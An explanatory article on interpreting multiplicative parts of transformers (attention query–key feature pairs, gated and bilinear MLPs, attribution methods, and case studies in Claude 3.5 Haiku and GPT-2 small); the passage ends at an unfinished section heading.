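# Interpreting Multiplicative Parts of Neural Networks: Feature Interactions in Attention, Gated MLPs and Bilinear Layers

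## Why multiplication produces so many terms to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, step by step. Most of this work now concerns the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Much of a transformer only adds and rescales vectors, and a sum is easy to take apart because each term has the same effect whatever the others are. But some parts multiply two signals that both depend on the text, so the effect of each signal depends on the other. Expanding the product then gives a term for every pair of components, one from each signal.

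### Features and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer takes a linear projection of it as input and adds an output back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions through several heads that run in parallel, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately.

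The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Single coordinates have no special status, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activations that represent a property of the input, such as "this token is a first name". If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is active with strength $z_i$, the activation vector is roughly the sum of all the $z_i d_i$.

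A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, an effect called interference. One of the paper's toy networks had two dimensions for five features. When the features were always on, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, so they interfere less often and the network can tolerate storing more of them.

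The usual tool for recovering such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a Google release of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, write the two steps as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the feature directions. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and penalises the number of active features. The match is never perfect, so there is always a leftover error vector. A transcoder has the same build but a different target: it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so that its features can stand in for the neurons.

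### Where a transformer multiplies

The attention score is the clearest case. To decide how much position $q$ should draw on position $k$, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream at $q$ and a key vector from the residual stream at $k$, and takes their dot product. A softmax then turns the scores for all available positions into attention weights that add up to one. Merging the head's two weight matrices into a single query–key matrix gives

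$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

up to a constant scale. The expression is bilinear: hold either vector fixed and it is linear in the other.

The head then multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, a second product in which both factors depend on the text. The 2021 paper, part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how to avoid this by running the model once to record the attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. In the one-layer, attention-only model it analyses, the outputs of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. But freezing the weights leaves unexplained why a head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report that for many prompts this was the crux, and that their earlier diagrams of model computation, built on frozen attention, were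 useless there.

Handling attention weights and values separately also limits what one head can express. The head computes something like $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, so it cannot represent an arbitrary function of all three tokens. If a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

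MLP layers multiply too in many current models, among them the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Gemma families. In a gated MLP each hidden unit takes two linear readings of the residual stream, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the SwiGLU version as

$$\text{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)$$

The unit then adds that multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. Swish is a smooth curve, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. Gemma uses a similar curve, which makes the variant GeGLU. Suppose the gate detects "a verb comes next" and the other reading detects "the next token is *review*". The unit is strongly active only when a verb is expected, and the sign of its activation depends on whether the evidence is for or against *review*.

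Swish bends the product, so a SwiGLU unit is not exactly a sum over pairs of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study the layer that remains when one leaves the curve out. Hidden unit $a$ of this bilinear layer is

$$(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\,v_{aj}\,x_i x_j$$

which is an exact sum over pairs. The table of coefficients for one output is its interaction matrix. Both readings come from the same vector, so the entries for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ always act together and only their sum matters.

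### The score as a sum over pairs of features

Swapping the SAE's description of the residual stream into the attention score gives the formula on which most later work rests. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derive it in this form:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z_j\, s_{ij} + \text{bias terms}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, and $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position. The weight $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of direction $d_i$ projected with the head's query weights and direction $d_j$ projected with its key weights, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. Of these quantities, only the activations depend on the text.

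Take two features on each side, with query activations (3, 1), key activations (2, 4) and weights $s$ = [[0.5, 0], [−0.25, 1]].

| Query feature | Key feature | Activations | Weight | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 × 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 × 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 × 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 × 4 | 1 | 4 |

The score is 6.5. Doubling query feature 1 would raise it by 3, to 9.5. If key feature 1 were absent, the same doubling would not change the score.

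Real heads are more complicated. The SAE decomposes each side into features, a bias and an error, so the product has nine blocks of terms, only one of which contains feature–feature pairs. Most models also normalise the residual stream before a head reads it, a step Liu and Deng leave out of the derivation. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes $s_{ij}$ depend on the positions of the two tokens. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which depend only on differences between scores, so a pair that adds the same amount at every key position doesn't affect the weights.

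### Why crediting single features fails

It is clear how much each feature contributes to a sum, but not to a product. For example, if $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, their product is 6, and removing either one takes away all 6, so the two effects add up to 12. The same happens with the score in the worked example. Removing the two query features and the two key features one at a time lowers the score by 3, 3.5, 2.5 and 4, which adds up to 13, twice the score.

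Some attribution methods avoid the double count by construction. Integrated Gradients averages the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input, and its attributions always add up to the change in output. For $xy$ at $x = 3$, $y = 2$, with a baseline of zero, it gives 3 to each factor. But it gives the same two attributions at that point for $x + 1.5y$, which contains no product. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) make the general point that nobody can detect an interaction, where the strength of one input's influence depends on another input, from the attributions alone.

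Their remedy is to apply the attribution twice, which gives a number for every pair of inputs. The cross term between the two inputs is then zero for $x + 1.5y$ and 1.5 in each direction for $xy$, which distinguishes the two functions. They tested the idea on a very small problem, using data from a known formula with eight inputs that contained the products $3x_1x_2x_3$, $x_5x_6$ and $x_6x_7x_8$. They fitted a model to 500 noisy samples, and its pairwise attributions matched the true pattern of interactions. Applying the attribution a third time recovered the three-way structure.

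*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that no scoring rule can eliminate the error of single-feature attribution on products. The error for a subset of inputs is the gap between the sum of their scores and the true effect of inserting them together. For $xy$ at (3, 2), inserting either factor alone has no effect and inserting both yields 6. Scores of 3 and 3 are off by 3 on each single factor, while scores of 0 and 0 are off by 6 on the pair. No choice of scores brings the total error below 6. For larger products, the computed lower bounds grew exponentially with the number of features. Scoring groups of features instead can reduce the error to zero, and a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups.

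So the explanation has to be in terms of groups, and somebody has to find the right ones.

### Counting the candidates

A dictionary of 16,000 features gives 256 million query–key pairs for a single head, and that is the smallest dictionary size in *Gemma Scope 2*, whose SAEs go up to a million features. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features, which give about 4 billion or 66 billion pairs per head. The comparison table in *Llama Scope* (2024) lists dictionaries of 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Squaring the larger figure gives more than a quadrillion pairs.

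Nearly all of those feature pairs contribute nothing at any moment, because a term is zero unless both features are active. With 50 active features at each position, a realistic number given the model card's recommended 30 to 60, one head has 2,500 terms for each pair of tokens. A person could patiently read through that many, but in a 100-token prompt each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, which gives 5,050 pairs of positions and about 12.6 million terms for that one head.

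A bilinear layer has a similar problem. With 16,000 input features, it has about 128 million distinct feature pairs for each of its many output directions.

Interactions can also involve more than two features. The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, and stacking multiplicative layers raises the order. A set of $n$ inputs has $2^n$ subsets, each a possible interaction, so ten inputs give 1,024 and fifty give about a quadrillion. Shapley interaction indices divide credit among these subsets by a fixed rule, so this growth affects them directly.

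### One input, all inputs, and low rank

Having many *possible* terms would be harmless if only a few affected the output. People often express this hope by calling interactions "sparse", but the word can refer to different claims, and one can be true when another is false.

One claim is that, on a single input, a handful of the 2,500 active terms make up most of the score. In a toy model, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds that attention splits into a few large parts only when at least one relevant pair of features is present. For other token pairs the split stays diffuse, even late in training. The same paper reports that decompositions in Pythia, a family of open language models, generally became sparser during training. That result comes from heads and token pairs that earlier researchers had already identified as parts of a known circuit, where one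 would expect sparse decompositions, so it is little evidence about ordinary token pairs.

Even if few pairs matter on each input, it does not follow that few matter over all inputs. If each of a million prompts depended on five pairs, the full list could contain as few as five pairs or as many as five million. An explanation of the head can therefore be too long to be useful even when the explanation of each prompt is short.

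The short explanation can still mislead if the terms cancel. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads by rules of the form "this query feature looks for that key feature", but acknowledges that attention may depend on several pairs at once, with the outcome determined by the balance between positive and negative ones.

Low rank is a different kind of simplicity from sparsity. A table is sparse when few of its entries matter, and low-rank when a few directions are enough to express it, however many entries are non-zero. A head that attends from any of 200 name features to any of 300 title features with equal strength would have a table with 60,000 non-zero entries but a rank of one, and a single sentence could describe it. A head that matches each of 16,000 features only with itself would have a very sparse table, with 16,000 non-zero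 entries out of 256 million, but its rank would be 16,000.

No head of ordinary size could represent that second table exactly. Elhage and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that heads often work in just 64 or 128 dimensions. Every $s_{ij}$ is a dot product in that small space, so the rank of the whole table cannot exceed 128. Every such head is therefore already low-rank in one sense, since about 4 million numbers determine all 256 million entries. The open question is whether far fewer than 128 directions are enough to approximate the table well. The rank limit also makes the table less sparse. A head that approximates the matching table has to represent 16,000 features in at most 128 dimensions, so the entries that should be zero are small instead. Each may be negligible, but there are nearly 256 million of them, so their combined effect may not be.

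Sparsity also depends on the choice of features, since a table with few entries in one dictionary can have many in another. Rotating the axes does not change a matrix's rank. Researchers have therefore searched in two ways, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) mentions examples of both. Some start from SAE features, or learn a sparse mask that picks out matching ones. Others use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds a matrix's strongest directions without a dictionary. SVD may succeed on a head that still has no short list of feature pairs.

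## Query–key feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In July 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team used the sum over feature pairs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The team could already map the model's computation on a single prompt as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are active transcoder features, and each edge gives one feature's contribution to another in a later layer. Edges between token positions run through attention heads.

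The team built these graphs with frozen attention weights, so the graphs could not explain why a head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues explain that the graphs also left out which heads carried an edge. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the old graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This edge shows that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the first "Sally", but not why it attended there.

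The team had first tried two other tools, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Progress on Attention*. One was SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. The other was "multi-token transcoders", which imitate an attention layer with sparse features but reuse the attention weights of its heads. Many of the resulting features were easy to interpret, but neither tool could explain, even in principle, where the attention weights came from.

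### The terms of a score

The July method uses SAEs trained on the residual stream. With $F$ for the sum of the active features and $b$ for the SAE's bias, the nine blocks of terms in the score are

$$\text{score} = F_q^\top W_{QK} F_k + F_q^\top W_{QK}\, b + b^\top W_{QK} F_k + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + \text{five terms containing an error}$$

The first block splits into one number per feature pair, and the next two into one number per feature. Kamath and colleagues call these numbers QK attributions. Together with the error terms, they add up to the attention score. The researcher sorts the attributions by magnitude and reads the list from the top, with a description next to each feature.

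A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key feature raises or lowers the score of tokens with that feature, whatever the query token is. A term that involves the key-side bias is the same at every key position (leaving aside normalisation and position encoding), so it cancels in the softmax. Error terms can be as large as any others, but they have no description, so their part of the score remains unexplained.

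He, Ge and colleagues (2024) had already used this expansion in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They split attention scores into pairs of dictionary features in a transformer with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. One head in the second layer attends to the opponent's moves. For one of its large scores, the leading terms paired features and position embeddings that marked one move as black with others that marked the earlier move as white. So the head finds the opponent's moves by combining the colours of the two moves. About 1,000 features were active at each position in this tiny model, which makes about a million pairs per score, and He and colleagues showed only the most important ones. Other researchers then applied the expansion to language models, in one case with a learned mask that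 keeps only a few pairs.

### Finding the heads that matter

A list of feature pairs explains one head at one pair of positions. Large models have too many heads to check one by one, so Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried a given edge of the graph.

That is hard when the two features are several layers apart. The signal may pass through one head or a chain of heads, and it can skip any layer by staying in the residual stream. With 16 heads per layer, there are 17 ways through each layer and about 1.4 million routes through five layers, before counting the intermediate token positions. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features.

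Their solution was to cut the routes at every layer. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer and drew edges only between features in adjacent layers. Several heads can still share an edge, but no chain of heads can. The attention part of the edge is then a plain sum over heads, and the contribution of head $h$, its head loading, is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot A_h(p_s, p_t)$$

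Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output weights, and $A_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. A head gets a high loading if it attends strongly and converts the source direction into the target direction.

This way of cutting the routes leaves the effects that pass through MLP layers nonlinear, unlike in a transcoder graph, so the attributions may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs, which cut the routes too, but the reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse, then measures how many heads and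 token pairs carry each edge.

The loading and the QK attributions measure different things and often involve different features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* points out that the features a head copies may differ from those that determine where it attends.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads copy a "Sally" feature, but a separate two-step process directs their attention to the token they copy it from.

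First, heads at the first "Sally" attend back to "Aunt". Their attention scores come mostly from query-side "first name" features paired with key-side features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later, at the second "Aunt", a small set of heads attends to "Sally". Some of the leading feature pairs there search for any name, and others search for names of aunts and uncles.

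To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3–10% of all heads in the model. They scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" up or down only in the input to those heads' query–key computation, which left what the heads copied unchanged. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic aunt names.

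This is good evidence that the feature matters for attention, since the intervention directly affected nothing else. But 3–10% is a lot of heads for one simple rule. The paper's tentative explanation is that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers compensate. Consistent with this, freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads reduced the number of heads needed by more than half. A pair that takes one line to describe therefore represents entries in the tables of many heads. The description also omits position, although attention should presumably favor the nearest name if a text mentions several aunts.

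In a variant, the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the prompt ends at the second "Aunt Mary". Haiku completes it with "Sue". Two feature pairs contribute independently to the attention score. One has "Mary" on the query side and "token after Mary" on the key side, and the other has "name of aunt/uncle" on both sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak.

| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt/uncle |
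|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | strong | weak |
| **Query: name of aunt/uncle** | weak | strong |

This table has rank at least two because its diagonal entries are strong and both cross terms are weak. In a rank-one table, every entry is a row strength times a column strength, so the product of the diagonal entries equals the product of the cross terms, and the cross terms couldn't both be weak. The paper calls even this table "a dramatic oversimplification" because several other kinds of pairs also contribute. For example, the query-side bias pairs with general name features, which suggests that these heads favour names whatever the query token is.

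### Opposites and multiple-choice answers

When a French sentence asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku completes it with "grand" (big). The team had guessed earlier that special heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but could not explain what would activate them on this prompt. Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Their attention scores involved "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. The feature pairs thus explain when the heads act, and the heads' value and output weights convert small into large.

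The multiple-choice prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865. The old graph had an edge from the letter "B" to the answer "B" but didn't show how the model chose it. The heads that carry this edge respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. These features interact with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" features on option B, and in two further experiments also raised them on A or on C. The model's answer shifted with the steering. It is still unclear how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error terms hide the inputs from other tokens.

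In a November follow-up on these heads, Anthropic's team tested Haiku on 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly (*Circuits Updates*, 2025). When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" features were still more active over the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model apparently still represented the right answer. The usual positive query–key pair was also still active, but a negative pair now competed with it. The negative pair combined a query-side feature for refusing a request and offering an alternative with key-side features for harmful phrases. Steering against the single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did steering against it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads.

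The researchers also compared this pair with 1,000 random pairs in one of the heads, and its value was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, about one pair in 3,000 is at least that negative, so a dictionary of 10 million features would contain more than 30 billion such pairs. The steering result is much better evidence, but it is incomplete on the key side. Raising the harm feature over the wrong option brought accuracy back to 81%, but lowering it over the correct option did not reliably restore the answers. One possible reason is that error terms also interact with the refusal feature, in ways the researchers have not worked out.

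Language models in general might use "correct answer" features to answer multiple-choice questions, and some evidence from other models supports this. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt found that a linear readout of the residual stream at the newline after each option can often detect whether that option is correct.

If the options come before the question, a transformer that reads left to right can't mark an option as correct while processing it, as the blog post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* notes. The post tested three combinations of Llama 3 models and question types with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, and listed the heads responsible for 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical. So the feature pair found on one Haiku prompt can't be the whole rule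 for answering multiple-choice questions. This doesn't refute the Haiku result, since the question came first in that prompt and, as the post notes, the same heads could use different features in each order.

### Two kinds of heads that check a statement

Asked to answer yes or no whether the color of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes". If the prompt has "red" instead, it answers "No". The obvious mechanism would be to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the stated one, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for that. Instead, two groups of heads compare the colour directly with "banana". The same feature pairs enter both groups' scores with opposite signs:

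| Feature pair (query, key) | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow, banana | raises the score | lowers the score |
| red, banana | lowers the score | raises the score |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", it adds a feature for plausible properties of things. A discordance head adds one for statements that don't fit. Later layers turn these features into "Yes" or "No".

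To test this, the researchers changed only the query-side input to these heads on the yellow prompt, raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more. The answer flipped to "No", even with moderate steering. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also flipped the answer, though scaling several heads together had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

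The same heads also check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23, and "No" if the 5 is changed to a 6. At "23", a query-side feature for numbers that go up in fives interacts with the key-side feature for "5" or "6". With "5", the interaction raises the score of the concordance heads and lowers that of the discordance heads. With "6", these effects reverse. Here too, there was no clear sign that the model first computes the sum.

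The eigenvalues of the query–key matrix, which can be computed without a feature dictionary, are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. This fits a general preference for matching or mismatching content, beyond the examples of bananas and fives. If the preference is general, a full explanation of a head could be long. Each prompt has a short list of feature pairs, but the head could have a different list for every fact it can check.

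### What a list of pairs leaves out

The pairs add up to a score, but the softmax makes the attention a position receives depend on the scores at other positions too. If two positions have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third position with a score of 7 reduces the first position's share to 5%, although its score and the pairs that make it up have not changed. Explaining why a head attends to one token may therefore require explaining why it does not attend to the others.

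He et al. acknowledged this limitation in their Othello work, and the Haiku method has it too. Kamath et al. can compute the feature pairs, including the negative ones, at every position, but they have to look through the pairs manually to find the important inhibitory effects.

The case studies name the leading pairs on each prompt, but they don't measure how many pairs it takes to reach, say, 90% of a score, or how much of a typical score consists of error terms. The authors chose the prompts themselves, several because the old graphs had failed on them, and they call the studies first attempts. The interventions show that the named features affect behaviour on those prompts, but they give little idea of how often a short list of pairs would be enough on ordinary text.

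A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. Jermyn and colleagues compared multi-token transcoders whose features could each draw on several heads with ones whose features could each use only one. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that the model spreads some attention behaviours over several heads. If so, the list of feature pairs for any one head would show only part of such a behaviour.

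Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's activations, but they can try similar methods on open models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs with interpretable attention for Qwen3-1.7B. The method comes from OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that did the Othello work.

### The same heads on ordinary text

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, returned to Haiku with a tool that shows what a head attends to across a large sample of text and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. The feature pairs are sometimes as clear as those in the case studies. For example, one head attends from "gleam" in a poem back to the line break after "dream", and its leading feature pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a newline after an "ee" sound.

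An earlier study of how the model tracks line width had found another head, which attends from one newline to an earlier one. On ordinary text, this head also does two unrelated things. It connects the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two pieces of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". The activations for the three behaviours form separate clusters. For years, the leading pair is the "current token is 1" feature and the feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues substituted successive years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the lists for single prompts did not show.

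A third head, which was harder to understand, attends from the name of a country to things that do not belong there. In 98% of 185 test sentences claiming that five cities are all in one country when one of them is not, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights show the same pattern. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have slightly similar directions (average cosine similarity +0.17). The query and key weights change this similarity to −0.47, while the value for cities in other countries is about zero.

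The rule fit less neatly on real text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". The leading pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambian feature that an earlier head had copied to the "a". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The rule therefore explains why the weight is low for Zambia but not why it is so high for Ivory Coast, and many of the head's other examples did not clearly fit the rule.

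The multiple-choice head is the hardest case for counting, because it also helps the model classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. None of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. In each case a key feature marks some content as relevant and a query feature signals that the model is about to produce such content, but the features differ from case to case. This could explain the Llama result, where the same heads worked with both orders of question and options. The head's key weights bring features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream close together, which suggests that the head treats them as versions of the same thing.

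If so, a list of pairs would describe this head badly because it would split a single behaviour into many entries. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has just one behaviour, but they have looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test. They also don't know how many directions such a description would need. Two to six would be manageable, but some behaviours may need nearly as many as the head has dimensions.

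## How many query–key pairs GPT-2 small needs

The Haiku studies by Kamath and colleagues left open how many feature pairs a head uses over all text. A year earlier, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had counted feature pairs directly in GPT-2 small. This 2019 OpenAI model is far weaker than Haiku, but its weights are public and it has only 12 layers of 12 heads. In each of the three layers studied, between 25,000 and 51,000 of the roughly 69 million possible pairs were enough to reproduce the attention pattern closely.

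### Training on the pattern instead of the vectors

An ordinary SAE has to reproduce a whole activation vector. Wynroe and Sharkey argue that this is wasteful for queries and keys, because much of their variation has no effect on where a head attends. They call this variation attention-irrelevant variance.

Queries and keys can vary in ways that barely affect a head's output, mostly because of the softmax. Suppose three tokens have scores of 8, 1 and −3. The first gets 99.9% of the attention and the second about 0.09%. If the second score also falls to −3, its share drops to 0.002%, which makes almost no difference to the head's output. But a dictionary trained to reproduce the key vector would still need features to capture that four-point fall. The residual stream also carries information that only later layers use. This information ends up in a head's queries and keys too, unless the head's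 weights map it to exactly zero.

Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained two transcoders for each layer, one for queries and one for keys. Each takes the normalised residual stream as input and outputs the query or key vectors for all 12 heads at once, using a dictionary of 2,400 features. The main training loss is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the attention pattern computed from the two transcoders' outputs and the model's true pattern.

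One auxiliary loss pairs reconstructed keys with true queries, and another pairs reconstructed queries with true keys. Without these losses, the transcoders could rotate all the reconstructed queries and keys in the same way. Every dot product would stay the same, and therefore so would the attention pattern, but the reconstructed vectors would no longer match the model's.

After training, only 14 to 20 features were active on each side at a time, so one head has 196 to 400 active pairs for two given tokens, compared with 2,500 when 50 features are active on each side. In an early comparison, Wynroe and Sharkey also trained dictionaries to reproduce the vectors themselves. These dictionaries needed about 16,000 features to get a comparably good attention pattern, although the researchers had not spent much time optimising them.

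### Masking the table of pairs

The transcoders describe the queries and keys, but not how query features interact with key features. Multiplying the transcoders' output weights together gives a weight $s_{ijh}$ for every query feature $i$, key feature $j$ and head $h$. There are 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 of these weights, or about 69 million.

Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons not to simply keep the largest entries. The weights do not reflect how strongly the features activate in real text, and two features can have a large weight between them without ever occurring together in the right order. The model may place such features close to each other to save space, since the interference would do no harm.

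Instead, they trained a mask, with one number $m_{ijh}$ for each entry:

$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z_j\, s_{ijh}\, m_{ijh} + \text{bias term}$$

All mask values start at one. Training rewards a close match to the true attention pattern and penalises non-zero mask values, so an entry remains only if it improves the match enough to outweigh the penalty. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the table in layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero).

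When Wynroe and Sharkey put the reconstructed pattern back into the running model, the model recovered almost all of the performance it loses when the pattern is set to zero. This is a lenient test because, as they point out, zeroing the pattern in one of these layers does less harm than removing other components.

Wynroe and Sharkey also checked the method on two layer-10 heads that earlier researchers had studied using sentences where the model must supply one of two names. One head copies names and the other suppresses copying. In both, the most active pair had a key feature for names. A second query feature, which activates on titles that a name should follow, also pairs strongly with this key feature, much as in the Aunt Sally prompt. The name-copying head responds more strongly to some query features than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this may explain why GPT-2 has several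 heads that seem to do the same job, since each could specialise in different reasons for attending to an earlier name.

Among randomly chosen features, one pair connects months with earlier numbers that could be the day. Many other pairs remained opaque.

### What the count shows

Most of the 99.9% was easy to remove. Between 80% and 95% of the features in the dictionaries died during training, meaning they no longer activate, so the mask can delete all their entries without any effect. The last column below gives the number of remaining entries, counting only live features.

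| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries across 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 0.91 million |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 0.48 million |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1.51 million |

Dead features alone thus account for about 98% to 99% of the original table. Wynroe and Sharkey acknowledge this in a footnote and put the sparsity among live features at 80–90%. Their other figures imply 89% to 98%, so the numbers may not all come from the same runs. On either estimate, the mask removed most of the live entries, but this is much less dramatic than the headline result.

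Each live query feature still has about 8 to 30 key features per head on average. The 25,000 to 51,000 surviving entries are a real compression of the layer's query and key matrices, which contain about 1.2 million numbers, but they are too many for anyone to check by hand. A reader would also need to understand the 400 to 740 live features themselves.

Those features are harder to interpret than one might hope, because they are active on many more tokens than the features of ordinary SAEs from the same layers. The mask helped to explain one very common query feature, which had a strong connection to a key feature that is active only on the beginning-of-text token. Heads often attend to that token when they have nothing useful to do, so the query feature may serve to turn a head off, which would need to happen often. This doesn't explain the other common features.

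The high death rate could mean that attention uses surprisingly few of the features in the residual stream. It could also be a training fault, since Wynroe and Sharkey did not use the standard technique for reviving dead features. They think both may play a part. They lean towards the first explanation, partly because the number of live features hardly changed with the dictionary size or learning rate.

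A more basic problem is that training a mask to be sparse will uncover any sparsity that exists. The count depends on how heavily the training penalises each entry, and a heavier penalty would give a shorter list and a worse match. Wynroe and Sharkey also didn't compare the count with that for a model with random weights, which would show how much of the sparsity comes from the model's training. So the result is best read as showing that, for three layers of one small model, there is a dictionary in which a fairly sparse table reproduces attention well, though some of the deleted pairs may still matter.

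For example, suppose two pairs always occur together, one adding 3 to a score and the other subtracting 3. The mask can delete both without changing the score, although removing either one alone would change it a lot. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stricter test that would catch this. They split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts and require the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is wholly or partly removed. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most. Their parts are pieces of weight matrices that can span several heads, so they don't provide a new count of feature pairs, but the same test could be applied to a mask over pairs.

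### Rules for what a head writes

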